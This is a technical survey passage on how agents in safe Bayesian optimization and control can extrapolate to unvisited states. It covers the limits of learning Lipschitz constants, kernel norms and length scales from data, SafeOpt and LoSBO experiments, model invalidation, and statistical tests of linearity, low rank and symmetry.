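4. Add each recorded V to the speed of 4 that the new command should produce, apply the fitted function of Z, and average.

The result, 17, is correct. A straight line fitted to energy use against command, with commands spread evenly from 0 to 1, would predict about 8.3.

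The drone has never received the command 2, but gusts have sometimes pushed its speed to 4 or more, about 2% of the time at A = 1. The agent therefore has data on how speed affects energy use in the relevant range. It still has to assume linearity to extrapolate the command's effect on speed, but the causal structure lets it confine that assumption to the link where it is plausible. In theory the method works for any command if V can take any value, but in practice a command of 5 would need data on speeds near 10, which would require a gust eight standard deviations above average.

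Saengkyongam and colleagues also cover the case where the agent sees only a complicated function of Z, such as a camera image. They train a network to compress the image into a few numbers whose average must be linear in A. Under their assumptions, these numbers match Z up to a linear rescaling and a shift, which is enough for the same procedure to work.

### When only part of the state is new

A state can be unlike anything the agent has seen and still give the relevant mechanism a familiar input. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the hidden causes of an image into a part c, which stays within the range of the training data, and a part s, which may fall outside it. They assume that the correct label depends only on c. In a picture of a cow on the moon, c describes the familiar cow and s describes the new background.

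Their results depend on how much of the image s affects. If s changes only a limited set of pixels, as a background does, a learner can recover c no matter how far s is from its training range. If s can change every pixel, as a camera angle does, they require that c has finitely many possible values, that these values produce clearly different images, and that s is close to its training range. If the label depends on s as well as c, extrapolation is impossible without further assumptions.

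Yi and colleagues' criterion applies when a new condition changes the hidden variables themselves. They measure the effect of condition a as log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀), where c now stands for all the hidden variables and a₀ is a baseline condition. In one common family of models, if the effects of two conditions add, the log ratio for their combination is the sum of their separate log ratios, up to a constant. Two models that match on each condition separately therefore also match on the combination.

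## Whether smoothness constants and kernel settings can be learned from visited states

Causal invariance does not determine how a mechanism responds to an input it has never received, so an agent predicting that response often assumes it is smooth. Any smoothness bound needs a number, such as a Lipschitz constant L, a limit B on the RKHS norm, or a kernel's length scale. An agent can learn from its data that such a number is too small, but never that it is large enough. Statisticians have proved several versions of this result. Engineers still need a number, and they disagree about which extra assumption to use to choose it.

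### Lower limits without upper limits

Two visited points give a lower bound on L. If they are 1 apart and f takes the values 1 and 4 there, L is at least 3. A lower bound on K, the limit on the second derivative (how fast the slope changes), requires three points. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (2016) compares the value at the middle point with the straight line through the outer two. If f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 2, the line passes 1 below f(1), so K is at least 2.

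No number of such comparisons gives an upper limit. In the running example, where f(x) = x throughout [0, 1], suppose the agent doubles the steepest slope it has seen and sets L = 2. If f had slope 5 beyond x = 1, the agent would have seen the same data and chosen the same L, which would be too small. Multiplying by 10 instead would fail if that slope were 11. A formula that gives a valid upper limit for every function must always return infinity. Noisy measurements don't help, because if two functions agree throughout the visited region, any set of measurements there is equally likely under both. Khan and colleagues' check on the yeast data can't provide an upper limit either.

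Engineering problems naturally produce functions that are gentle where an agent has been and steep elsewhere. Suppose a controller multiplies a system's distance from its resting point by a at every step, and the system starts at distance 1. After 100 steps the distance is a¹⁰⁰. The slope of this function stays below 0.003 for a between 0 and 0.9, but is about 1.25 million at a = 1.1. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, and they expect functions to be least smooth in the regions that a safe agent avoids. If they are right, the slopes a careful agent has seen are a biased sample that understates how steep the function is in those regions.

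*One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) finds the same asymmetry in many features of an unknown distribution. A statistician can be 95% confident that a distribution has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because further peaks may be too small to detect. The lower bound is the smallest value of the feature among all distributions that fit the data well enough.

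The same reasoning applies to slopes. Suppose an agent knows f only to within 0.01 on [0, 1], and its estimate is the line f(x) = x. Any function that close to the line must rise by at least 0.98 between x = 0 and x = 1, so L is at least 0.98. But x + 0.01 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.01 of the line, and its slope reaches 101.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) uses this approach to estimate L. The estimate is the smallest constant for which some function fits the noisy measurements, and Keslin proves that it converges to the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. Keslin also suggests that a user can make the estimate exceed the true constant more often by accepting a lower confidence level. That can offset noise, but it can't account for slopes in places the agent never samples. In the running example, an agent that samples only from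 [0, 1] will converge on L = 1, whatever f does outside that interval.

### Hidden ripples and unseen slopes

The examples so far contain two obstacles. First, f may have ripples inside the visited region that are too fine for noisy or widely spaced measurements to detect. Second, f may be steep outside that region, which no measurement inside it could detect, however precise.

Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proved a theorem that covers both. It concerns *honest intervals*, which contain the truth at their stated rate for every function in an assumed class. The theorem shows that, for the usual smoothness classes, an honest interval cannot adjust to the data so that it is short when the function is smooth and long when it is rough.

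The proof takes two functions, f₀ and f₁, that produce similar data, along with all the weighted averages of the two. A 95% interval has to contain each function's value at x at least 95% of the time when that function is the true one. Because the data look much the same under f₀, the interval must also contain most of these values when f₀ is true. Its average length is therefore at least

(1 − α − ε/4) · |f₁(x) − f₀(x)|

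where α is the permitted failure rate and ε measures how much the two distributions of data differ, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they never overlap. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the interval must on average be at least 90% as long as the gap between the two functions.

For unseen slopes, ε is zero. If the agent allows slopes of up to M in the running example, f(2) can be anything from 1 − M to 1 + M, and all these possibilities produce identical data on [0, 1]. An honest 95% interval must have an average length of at least 0.95 × 2M, which is 3.8 for M = 2 and 9.5 for M = 5. This minimum applies even if f is the straight line, and more data from [0, 1] will not reduce it.

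For hidden ripples, f₁ is f₀ plus a bump too narrow to detect with n noisy measurements. If the class limits only the slope, to at most M, the length of the interval is proportional to (M/n)^(1/3). More data therefore rule out more bumps only slowly, and raising M a thousandfold makes the interval ten times as long. The interval doesn't get shorter when the function is much smoother than the class requires, since Low's lower limit on its length depends on how far the function's slopes fall short of M. Even for an infinitely differentiable function, the interval has to allow for the bumps that M permits.

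Some intervals do adjust to the data, such as those Low cites by Hengartner and Stark for functions that never decrease. These functions can't rise and then fall, as a bump does, so the assumption rules out many of the ripples that cause the trouble.

Estimating f is much easier than stating how accurate the estimate is. Hoffmann and Nickl (2011), in *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands*, note that some estimators are about as accurate without being given a function's smoothness as they could be with it. But the user can't tell how accurate they are. The paper also constructs "dishonest" intervals, which eventually achieve their stated rate for each fixed function. The amount of data needed depends on the function, so a user never knows whether there is enough. To make the intervals honest, the user has to exclude rough functions that are too close to smooth ones for any test to separate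 them.

### Constants chosen without saying so

Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, argue that some statistical methods that appear to avoid choosing a smoothness constant still choose one implicitly. One popular method, undersmoothing, averages the data over windows narrow enough that the error from f's curvature should be negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on how curved f is, so each window width implies a limit on the curvature. They show how to calculate that limit, and that stating it explicitly gives a shorter confidence interval with the same guarantee.

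The choice of smoothness constant can change a study's conclusions. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed data on counties that received help in applying for Head Start, an American preschool programme, where earlier researchers had found a large effect on child mortality. They found much more uncertainty than the original study reported, unless they assumed that the underlying function was almost straight.

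They recommend setting the limit from knowledge of the subject, and also offer a rule of thumb, which is to fit a fourth-order polynomial to the data and use its largest second derivative. Noack and Rothe (2019), in *Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs*, compared this rule in simulations with another that doubles the curvature of a quadratic fit. The fourth-order rule tended to overestimate the curvature, which made the intervals too wide. The quadratic rule mostly worked well, but it severely underestimated the curvature of the most curved functions, so its intervals for those functions missed the true value too often.

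Halving or doubling the true limit mostly made little difference to how often the intervals contained the truth. A constant that is wrong by a factor of two may therefore be adequate, at least for functions like the simulated ones. But these results cover only hidden curvature and a short extrapolation to the edge of the data. Predictions far outside the visited region are much more sensitive to the constant.

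### Kernel settings and norms

Users of Gaussian processes usually choose the kernel's settings by maximizing the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability density the process assigns to the measurements. For n measurements y with noise variance λ², its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + λ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + λ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

The first term rewards settings that fit the measurements, and the second penalises settings flexible enough to fit almost anything. Both depend on the kernel only through K, which holds the covariances between visited points, so two kernels that agree on every pair of visited points have the same marginal likelihood, however much their predictions differ at unvisited points.

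Take the earlier example of a single exact measurement, f(1) = 1, with the squared exponential kernel and B = 2. The matrix K is the single number 1 for every length scale, so the marginal likelihood doesn't favour any of them. The interval for f(2) still depends heavily on the choice:

| Length scale | Interval for f(2) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.58 to 1.85 |
| 1 | −0.77 to 1.98 |
| 2 | 0.07 to 1.70 |

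An agent with a safety threshold of 0 would go to x = 2 only with the longest of these length scales. With more measurements, the marginal likelihood would usually favour one length scale, but only as a description of the visited region. A kernel whose length scale is 1 up to x = 1 and 0.01 beyond that would fit data from [0, 1] exactly as well as one with a length scale of 1 everywhere. Most users never consider such a kernel, because standard kernels assume the same length scale everywhere.

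A length scale that is too long can also invalidate the norm limit. Fiedler and colleagues warn that a function may fall outside a kernel's space if the settings are wrong, even when the type of kernel is right. For example, the bump exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 when the length scale is 1, but its norm is infinite for any length scale of √2 or more. If the estimated length scale is 50% too long, no finite norm limit B holds for this function.

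The norm is no easier to estimate. From exact measurements, an agent can calculate N, the smallest norm of any function that fits them. The true function also fits them, so its norm is at least N. If the agent used N as the limit B, the multiplier β = √(B² − N²) would be zero, and the agent would be unjustifiably certain of its prediction at every point, however far from the measurements.

Noisy data cause a similar problem in practice. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) reports simulations in which the norm of the Gaussian process mean approaches the true norm from below as measurements accumulate. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Some formulas express the norm in terms of a function's frequencies, which helps with intuition, but to use them an engineer would have to know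 how much of each frequency the unknown function contains.

### Unsafe choices when the norm is a guess

Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens when users guess β, the interval's multiplier. Existing versions of SafeOpt, which tries only options that its intervals certify as safe, typically set β to 2, 3 or 4 instead of calculating it. They generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each. They gave it the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope, so that only β was in doubt. With a calculated β, the chance of an unsafe choice was supposed to be at most 1%.

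The last column below shows how far the algorithm's final choice had moved from the safety threshold toward the best possible value. The last row is for LoSBO, the researchers' alternative.

| Method | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Unsafe runs on average | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 2,862 of 10,000 | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 1,338 of 10,000 | 0.859% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
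| SafeOpt, B = 10 (the true norm) | 0 | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0 | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The figures of 2,862 and 1,338 come from the hardest of the 100 functions. The averages are far lower, and with B = 2.5 the average is below 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and someone tuning a single machine has only one, which might be a hard one.

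Overestimating the norm for safety also has a drawback, since it can keep SafeOpt from starting. With the true norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe choices, but 30% of runs never started. That share rose to 68% when the norm was set to twice its true value.

A separate experiment shows how β = 2 fails away from the data. For each of 100 functions with norm 10, the researchers generated 10,000 datasets with inputs between 0 and 1, then checked the intervals across inputs from −2 to 2. On average, 27% of the datasets gave intervals that missed the function somewhere in that range, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between functions. Far from the data, an interval with β = 2 runs from about −2 to 2, but a function with norm 10 can reach 10.

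Fiedler and colleagues also tried a length scale four times too long, with a rougher type of kernel. They report unsafe choices in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the overall rate can't exceed the worst function's rate, but either one means the rate exceeded the 1% limit for at least one function.

### Assumptions that make the constant learnable

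The impossibility results all allow any function in a broad class, so a researcher can avoid them by excluding some functions. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (Bull, 2011) excludes functions whose fine ripples are much rougher than their coarse ones. A function can be described as a sum of ripples of different widths, where a ripple of width w is at most M · w high. The function is *self-similar* if, for some fixed fraction ε, every sufficiently broad range of widths contains a ripple at least ε · M · w high.

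Suppose the visible ripples with the largest height-to-width ratio are 0.5 high and 0.25 wide, a ratio of 2. With ε = 0.5, M can be at most 2/0.5 = 4. A ripple 0.001 wide, too fine to detect, is then at most 0.004 high.

Bull proves that self-similarity is enough to construct honest intervals that adjust to an unknown M, and that even a slightly weaker version is not enough. Bull also shows that under one natural way of drawing functions at random, every function is self-similar for some ε with probability 1. The exclusions therefore seem mild, but the user still has to choose ε and how broad to make each range of widths. Bull suggests basing these choices on knowledge of the field or on convention, as statisticians do with the 95% confidence level. Self-similarity also addresses only hidden ripples. Bull's data come from the whole interval on which f is defined, so the method can't use data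 on [0, 1] to limit f(2).

Pfister and Bühlmann do address unseen slopes, by assuming that f is never more extreme outside the visited region than inside it. Their bound follows from Taylor's theorem. For a visited point x₀ and an unvisited point x,

f(x) = f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + … + f^(q)(ξ)(x − x₀)^q / q!

where ξ is some point between x₀ and x, and f^(q) is the derivative of order q. Only the last term can depend on the unvisited region. Replacing f^(q)(ξ) with the smallest and largest values of that derivative in the visited region gives a lower and an upper bound. Each x₀ gives an interval, and f(x) must lie in all of them.

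For q = 1, the assumption is that no slope elsewhere is outside the range of visited slopes. If those run from m to M and x is to the right of x₀, then

f(x₀) + m(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + M(x − x₀)

Pfister and Bühlmann prove that no tighter bounds follow from the assumption. The user doesn't have to supply a constant, only the order q.

In the running example, every visited slope is 1, so the method gives f(2) = 2 with width 0. This excludes the mirror, whose slope beyond x = 1 is −1. The width shrinks when the agent has seen fewer different slopes, which seems backwards for an agent with a small visited region.

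The choice of q matters too. If an agent observes f(x) = x² on [0, 1], the slopes run from 0 to 2, so with q = 1 the bound puts f(2) between 1 and 3. The observed second derivative is always 2, so with q = 2 the bound allows only f(2) = 4. That is correct if f continues as x², but if f continues from x = 1 as a straight line with slope 2, f(2) is 3. The data from [0, 1] are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine which order is right.

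For some systems the assumption fails badly. Suppose the agent has tried only controllers with values of a between 0 and 0.9. For a = 1.1, the bound with q = 1 puts the distance after 100 steps below 0.001, but the true distance is about 13,800.

### Norms estimated from random functions

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann estimate an upper limit on the norm by generating random functions that fit the data. Their assumption is that these functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true one. They set B to the average norm in a sample of q such functions plus a margin of

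R · √(ln(2/δ) / 2q)

where R is the range of possible norms and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With R = 10, q = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.5. It allows for the fact that 1,000 functions give only an approximate average. It makes no allowance for a true function that is rougher than the random ones.

The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues uses a norm near the top of the sample instead of the average. It assumes that the true function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. In their experiments, the method generated 1,000 functions at a time and could exclude up to about 77 of the largest norms. It then guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the limit is high enough with a probability of at least 90%.

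In a test on 200 functions, the estimated limit was too low for two of them. The test favoured the method because the functions were random combinations of kernel functions, much like those the method builds itself. The method also tuned a controller for a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

Tokmak and colleagues admit that the assumption is a prior belief about f, since nobody can sample from the process that produced the true function. They argue that guessing a limit on the norm also imposes a prior belief, and that theirs at least responds to data. This is a fair reply to someone who would otherwise guess the limit. It doesn't answer Low, because the guarantee now applies to functions drawn from a distribution rather than to every function in a class.

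Their method estimates a separate norm for each small region around the visited points, which helps whichever assumption the user prefers. A steep region far away then doesn't make the agent overcautious near its data, and an agent that moves in small steps only needs a constant for the region it is about to cross.

### Constants from outside the agent's data

Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should depend only on numbers an engineer can judge. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), needs the Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring y at x, it certifies every point x′ for which

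y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes one line: f(x) is at least y − E, and f(x′) is at most L · d(x, x′) lower. A Gaussian process still decides which certified point to measure next, so a bad kernel or a bad β can waste measurements but cannot make the agent unsafe. If L and E are right, the guarantee holds with certainty.

Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1 and the agent measures 0.95 at x = 1, where f is 1. With L = 2 and h = 0, it certifies points up to x = 1.425. If f falls with slope 3 beyond x = 1, then f(1.425) = −0.275, so a wrong L can lead the agent to an unsafe choice, just as a wrong B can.

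LoSBO did best in Fiedler and colleagues' comparison, but it used a Lipschitz constant calculated from the function it was trying to learn. The result therefore shows how useful the constant is to an agent that knows it, but not that an agent can know it. The researchers also give no guarantee that LoSBO finds the best reachable option, and they suspect that it fails to explore on some contrived functions.

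Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are also unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. They are right about estimation from data, and Fiedler and colleagues make the related point that estimating L takes measurements that already have to be safe. The case for L is that people can argue for a value without measuring f. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. For example, loose dry sand slides when it is steeper than about 34°, so the height of a sand dune changes by at most about 0.67 metres per metre. This limit applies to unvisited parts of the dune, but not to rock underneath.

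Experience with similar tasks can also provide a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose an engineer has tested 99 robots over their full range and calculated the Lipschitz constant of each. If the next robot comes from the same production process, so that any of the 100 is equally likely to have the largest constant, then the largest earlier constant is a valid upper limit for the new robot with at least 99% probability. The engineer doesn't need to know how the constants are distributed.

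This works only if the earlier robots visited states that the new one has not. If all 99 stayed in the same safe region, their constants describe only that region. The 1% risk is an average over robots, so an unusual robot may have a much higher risk, and a new design may not resemble the old ones.

### What would settle the choice in a given application

More data from the visited region would help with hidden ripples but not with unseen slopes, so the parties should first work out which of the two affects their decision. If it is unseen slopes, they can calculate the largest constant L at which the decision is still safe. In the running example with a threshold of 0, moving from x = 1 to x = 1.2 is safe if L is at most 5. Moving straight to x = 2 is safe only if L is at most 1, the smallest value the data allow. Any disagreement about moving to x = 1.2 is therefore about whether f could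 fall with a slope steeper than 5 between x = 1 and x = 1.2.

People could answer that question with evidence, such as a physical limit like the one on sand, or records from similar machines that have crossed the same stretch. If only expert opinion is available, Noack and Rothe recommend drawing some of the most extreme functions that each limit allows, so that experts can say which ones look implausible. They also recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible limits.

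The harm a mistake would do also matters. If a crash means only a failed trial, as with some robots, an engineer can tune β by trial and error, and one measurement at x = 1.2 will be more informative than any argument about L. If a mistake would injure a patient, the limit has to be right before the first trial, and the agent has no justification for leaving x = 1 unless someone can defend a limit of 5.

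## Whether on-policy data can test linearity, low rank, symmetry or invariance

Even an agent with a defensible constant may have assumed the wrong structure. It can test an assumption about unvisited states only through what the assumption implies about visited ones. In the running example, linearity implies that the observations between 0 and 1 fall on a straight line, and they do, so linearity has passed a test that it could have failed. Mirror symmetry about x = 1 remains untested because it only relates each visited point to a point between 1 and 2, where the agent has no observations. People disagree about whether passing the test is a reason to trust the linear prediction at x = 2.

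### Model invalidation

Control engineers have worked out this logic in detail. They often design controllers for a set of models, defined by a nominal model plus limits on the noise and on a *perturbation*, an unknown part of the dynamics. In *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) ask whether any noise and perturbation within those limits would reproduce the recorded inputs and outputs exactly. If none would, the data refute the model. Otherwise, the model can account for the existing data, but a future experiment may still refute it. They therefore consider the term "model validation" misleading, since engineers can only invalidate a model, and their earlier conference paper was titled *Model Invalidation* (1989).

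Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, developed tests that work directly on signals recorded over time. Smith and Dullerud, in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, restate one of their criteria. Suppose the perturbation turns inputs z into outputs v, is linear (though it may change over time), and has a gain of at most γ. Some perturbation of this kind fits the record exactly when, at every time t,

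v₁² + … + v_t² ≤ γ² · (z₁² + … + z_t²)

With γ = 0.5 and inputs of 1 and 1, γ² times the running sum of squared inputs is 0.25 at the first step and 0.50 at the second. Outputs of 0.4 and 0.5 pass because their running sums of squares, 0.16 and 0.41, are below these limits. Outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 fail at the second step, where the sum is 0.52. Smith and Dullerud say that data which pass *corroborate* the model, and add that the perturbation that fits the data need not match anything in the real system.

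*Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) proves that adding data can raise the smallest model uncertainty needed to explain the record but never lower it. The paper also calculates the largest uncertainty that the record permits, but that figure describes disturbances during the recorded experiment and does not limit what other inputs would reveal.

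A misfit can also have several explanations that give different predictions off-path. Smith and Doyle point out that an engineer can attribute all of it to noise or all of it to the perturbation. Suppose a motor's output should equal its input, but an input of 1 produces 1.2. If the error is noise of up to 0.2, an input of 10 will produce between 9.8 and 10.2. If it is a gain error of up to 20%, the output could be anywhere from 8 to 12. Engineers run many experiments to separate the two explanations, but an agent that always applies an input of 1 cannot separate them.

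Dullerud and Smith, in *Validation of model sets on the basis of closed-loop feedback system generated data*, apply the theory to systems running under feedback, which is how an agent generates on-policy data. Passing a test under feedback can mean very little. For example, under the rule u = −0.4x, the two systems that look identical both pass every test.

### Testing linearity

To test whether a function is linear, an agent can fit a line and look for a pattern in the *residuals*, the differences between the measurements and the fit. Suppose it takes 100 measurements at each of x = 0, 0.5 and 1, and the averages are 0, 0.44 and 1. A line through the outer two averages predicts 0.5 in the middle. If single measurements have a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap of 0.06 is about 2.4 times its standard error, and a conventional test at the 5% level rejects the line. But the test cannot distinguish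 f(x) = x + sin(2πx) from the line f(x) = x, because the sine term is zero at all three points.

In a *specification test*, the agent names an alternative in advance. For example, it might add a term c · x² to the model and check whether its estimate of c differs from zero by more than noise would explain. The test is then more sensitive to curvature but may not detect other departures from a line.

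Real systems are often linear only within limits. Suppose x′ = 0.9x + 0.5u holds for u between −1 and 1, but the motor can't push harder than it does at those limits. An agent whose inputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5 will see only linear behavior. It will then predict that an input of 4 adds 2 to the next state, when it actually adds 0.5.

Testing whether the value function is linear is harder, because the agent can only check whether each state's value matches, on average, the reward plus the next state's value. Suppose state A leads with equal probability to B, which gives a reward of 0, or to C, which gives a reward of 10, and the episode then ends. The true values of A, B and C are 5, 0 and 10. With these values, the squared mismatch in every episode is 25 at A and 0 at B or C. A false candidate that assigns A, B and C the values 5, 2 and 8 has a squared mismatch of 9 at A and 4 at the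 next state, for a total of 13. The false candidate has the lower total because the squared mismatch at A counts the random variation between B and C as error.

The agent could correct for randomness in the transitions if it had two independent next states for each state-action pair, but recorded data seldom contain them. Otherwise it needs an assumption like Bellman completeness. Jiang and Xie observe that without such an assumption, most standard methods cannot choose between two candidate value functions even when one is exactly right. They describe one method that can, BVFT, which groups state-action pairs if each candidate gives them nearly the same value and treats each group as a single unit. The number of groups doesn't depend on the number of states. However, the data must cover the pairs the policy would visit in this artificial grouped environment, which is a complicated condition.

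### What passing a linearity test is worth

In one case a passed test does limit the off-path error. Suppose the agent knows that f is a line plus a quadratic term everywhere, and has found a line that never misses f by more than e on [0, 1]. The miss is itself a quadratic polynomial. Among the quadratics that stay between −e and e on that interval, none is larger outside it than the Chebyshev polynomial

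e · [2(2x − 1)² − 1]

If a quadratic stays within e of a line on [0, 1], the gap between them can reach 17e at x = 2 and 49e at x = 3. For example, the line 1.08x − 0.01 stays within 0.01 of f(x) = x + 0.08x² on [0, 1]. At x = 2 the line gives 2.15 and f(x) is 2.32, and at x = 3 the line gives 3.23 and f(x) is 3.72.

The multiplier depends on how complicated the agent allows f to be. At x = 2 it is 99 for cubics and about 22.6 million for polynomials of degree 10. If f may bend at x = 1, as the family f_c in the running example does, no multiplier exists, because the misfit on [0, 1] is zero no matter how many measurements the agent takes there.

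A narrow policy makes even the quadratic case much worse. If the agent has data only from 0.9 to 1, the multiplier at x = 2 rises from 17 to 881. The largest misfit that a given curvature produces within this shorter interval is also 100 times smaller, so the agent needs 10,000 times as many measurements to detect the curvature equally well.

In practice the agent doesn't know e, only that the test did not reject the line. Suppose it spreads 100 measurements evenly over [0, 1], and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The specification test then misses a quadratic coefficient of 0.26 about half the time. If the agent treats a pass as proof of linearity, its estimate of f(2) is off by about 0.57, but its 95% interval extends only about 0.10 on either side of that estimate. With 10,000 measurements, the coefficient that the test misses half the time is ten times smaller. The error and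 the interval shrink by the same factor, so the error is still more than five times the interval's half-width.

Hoffmann and Nickl conclude that honest intervals require excluding rough functions that no test can detect, and they argue that the same reasoning applies to structural properties other than smoothness. An agent that tests for a structure and then relies on it therefore assumes that the truth does not violate that structure in a way no test can detect.

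### Testing low rank

If a table has rank d, its entries must satisfy an equation in every block of d + 1 states and d + 1 actions. For rank one, the equation is

M(1, 1) · M(2, 2) = M(1, 2) · M(2, 1)

The additive model requires the same equality with sums in place of products. In the earlier table with entries 2, 4 and 3, the agent could check neither equality until it tried action 2 in state 2. If it finds 6 there, the products agree and the sums differ by 1. If the error in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between the sums has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a difference of 1 is strong evidence against the additive model. If it finds 5, the products are 10 and 12, and their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

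Testing a higher rank requires a larger block. The simplest test of rank 5 requires six states in which the agent has tried the same six actions. If the agent takes its usual action 95% of the time and each of five others 1% of the time, it will need about 228 visits to a state, on average, to try all six there. Data from an agent that never varies its action in a given state can't refute even rank one, because a table that repeats each state's observed value across its row fits all the data and has rank at most one.

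The rank of an observed block can't exceed the rank of the whole table, so the data provide only a lower bound on the rank, as they do for a Lipschitz constant. In the earlier table with actions A, B and C, a second factor could affect only C even if A and B fit a rank-one pattern perfectly in a thousand more states. With noisy data, a test can also miss a factor that is weak in the observed block and strong elsewhere.

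### Testing symmetry

An agent can test a symmetry only if it has visited at least two members of the same orbit. Mirror symmetry about x = 0.5 would require f(0.2) = f(0.8), and the agent has observed both points, so it can reject that symmetry. With the mirror at x = 1, no two visited points share an orbit, so the agent cannot test it.

Angelotti and colleagues test a proposed symmetry by transforming every recorded transition and checking whether the results resemble the originals. In a grid world, the score is the share of transformed transitions that already occur in the data. For continuous states, they fit a probability density to the recorded transitions and set a cutoff so that 90% of those transitions have a higher density. The score is the share of transformed transitions whose density is also above the cutoff. If the score is above a threshold chosen by an expert, the method adds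 the transformed transitions to the training data.

They tried this on data from agents acting at random in three environments: a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around, CartPole, and Acrobot, in which a motor swings two linked poles. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Environment | Proposed symmetry | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | The opposite move leads back | Yes | 0.6 |
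| Grid | The same move has the same effect one cell on | Yes | 0.5 |
| Grid | The opposite move leads to the same cell | No | 0.0 |
| CartPole | Mirror the states and swap the pushes | Yes | 0.80 |
| CartPole | Shift the cart along the track | Yes | 0.25 |
| CartPole | Reverse only the starting position | No | 0.05 |
| Acrobot | Mirror the states and reverse the motor | Yes | 0.86 |
| Acrobot | Reverse only the motor | No | 0.35 |

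In the grid, adding data from the true symmetries improved the learned model, and adding data from the false ones made it worse. In Acrobot, even the true symmetry brought no clear improvement.

No single cutoff score separates the true symmetries from the false ones, since a false one in Acrobot scored 0.35 and a true one in CartPole averaged 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The false one scored this high because one of Acrobot's three actions leaves the motor off, and reversing the motor doesn't change that action. About a third of the transformed transitions are therefore identical to recorded ones, and roughly 90% of those exceed the density threshold by construction, which alone gives a score of about 0.30. Leaving out unchanged transitions would probably fix this case.

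Some true symmetries score low because the method gives a transformed transition no credit whether it contradicts the data or the agent has never tried that action in that state. Data from an agent that had worked only on one side of a symmetric room would give a true symmetry a score near zero. In the grid, a test that used only state-action pairs in the data would have found that the true symmetries always held and the false ones never did. The remaining pairs are untested, and Angelotti and colleagues trust the symmetry there by what they call a sort of "proof by induction".

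Statisticians avoid this confusion by separating the symmetry of the visits from the symmetry of the environment's response. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, have a test for each. To test the visits, they apply a random transformation to every data point and measure how far the data are from randomly transformed data. They then repeat the calculation on B transformed datasets and compute

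p = (1 + number of transformed datasets with at least as large a distance) / (1 + B)

With B = 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Their distance measure is the largest difference between the two datasets in the average of any function with an RKHS norm of at most 1.

An agent that spends most of its time on the right will fail this test even in a symmetric room, so it needs to test the response instead. It rotates each state and its outcome back to a standard orientation. If the response is symmetric, the rotated outcome may depend on the orbit but not on the state's original orientation. The agent can check this by testing for *conditional independence*. General tests of that kind have poor statistical properties, so *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) introduces tests specifically for symmetry. The exact versions keep the rate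 of false alarms below a chosen limit with a finite amount of data.

If every visit has the same orientation, the agent still has nothing to compare. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proposes a measure that can serve as a warning. A classifier learns to tell original data points from randomly transformed ones. If an environment has r orientations and a share θᵢ of the visits have orientation i, the best possible accuracy is

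1 − ½ · Σ min(1/r, θᵢ)

Suppose a classifier must tell visited states from copies rotated at random by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, given equal numbers of each. Its best possible accuracy is 50% if the visits are spread evenly over the four orientations, 72.5% if the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and 87.5% if all the visits have one orientation. High accuracy shows that the agent has little data for testing whether the environment is symmetric, but it isn't evidence against the symmetry.

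*Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance* (2022) proves that its test will eventually detect any violation if, among other conditions, the data can fall arbitrarily close to every point in the space. It notes that practitioners usually meet this condition by restricting the space to the region where data occur, so the guarantee does not cover the unvisited region.

When states are continuous, rotating a visited state rarely gives exactly another visited state, so the agent has to compare near matches. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy note that an earlier test by Christie and Aston requires a known limit on how much the function can differ between two points. A test of symmetry can therefore depend on a smoothness assumption, which can be false if the function has variations too fine to detect.

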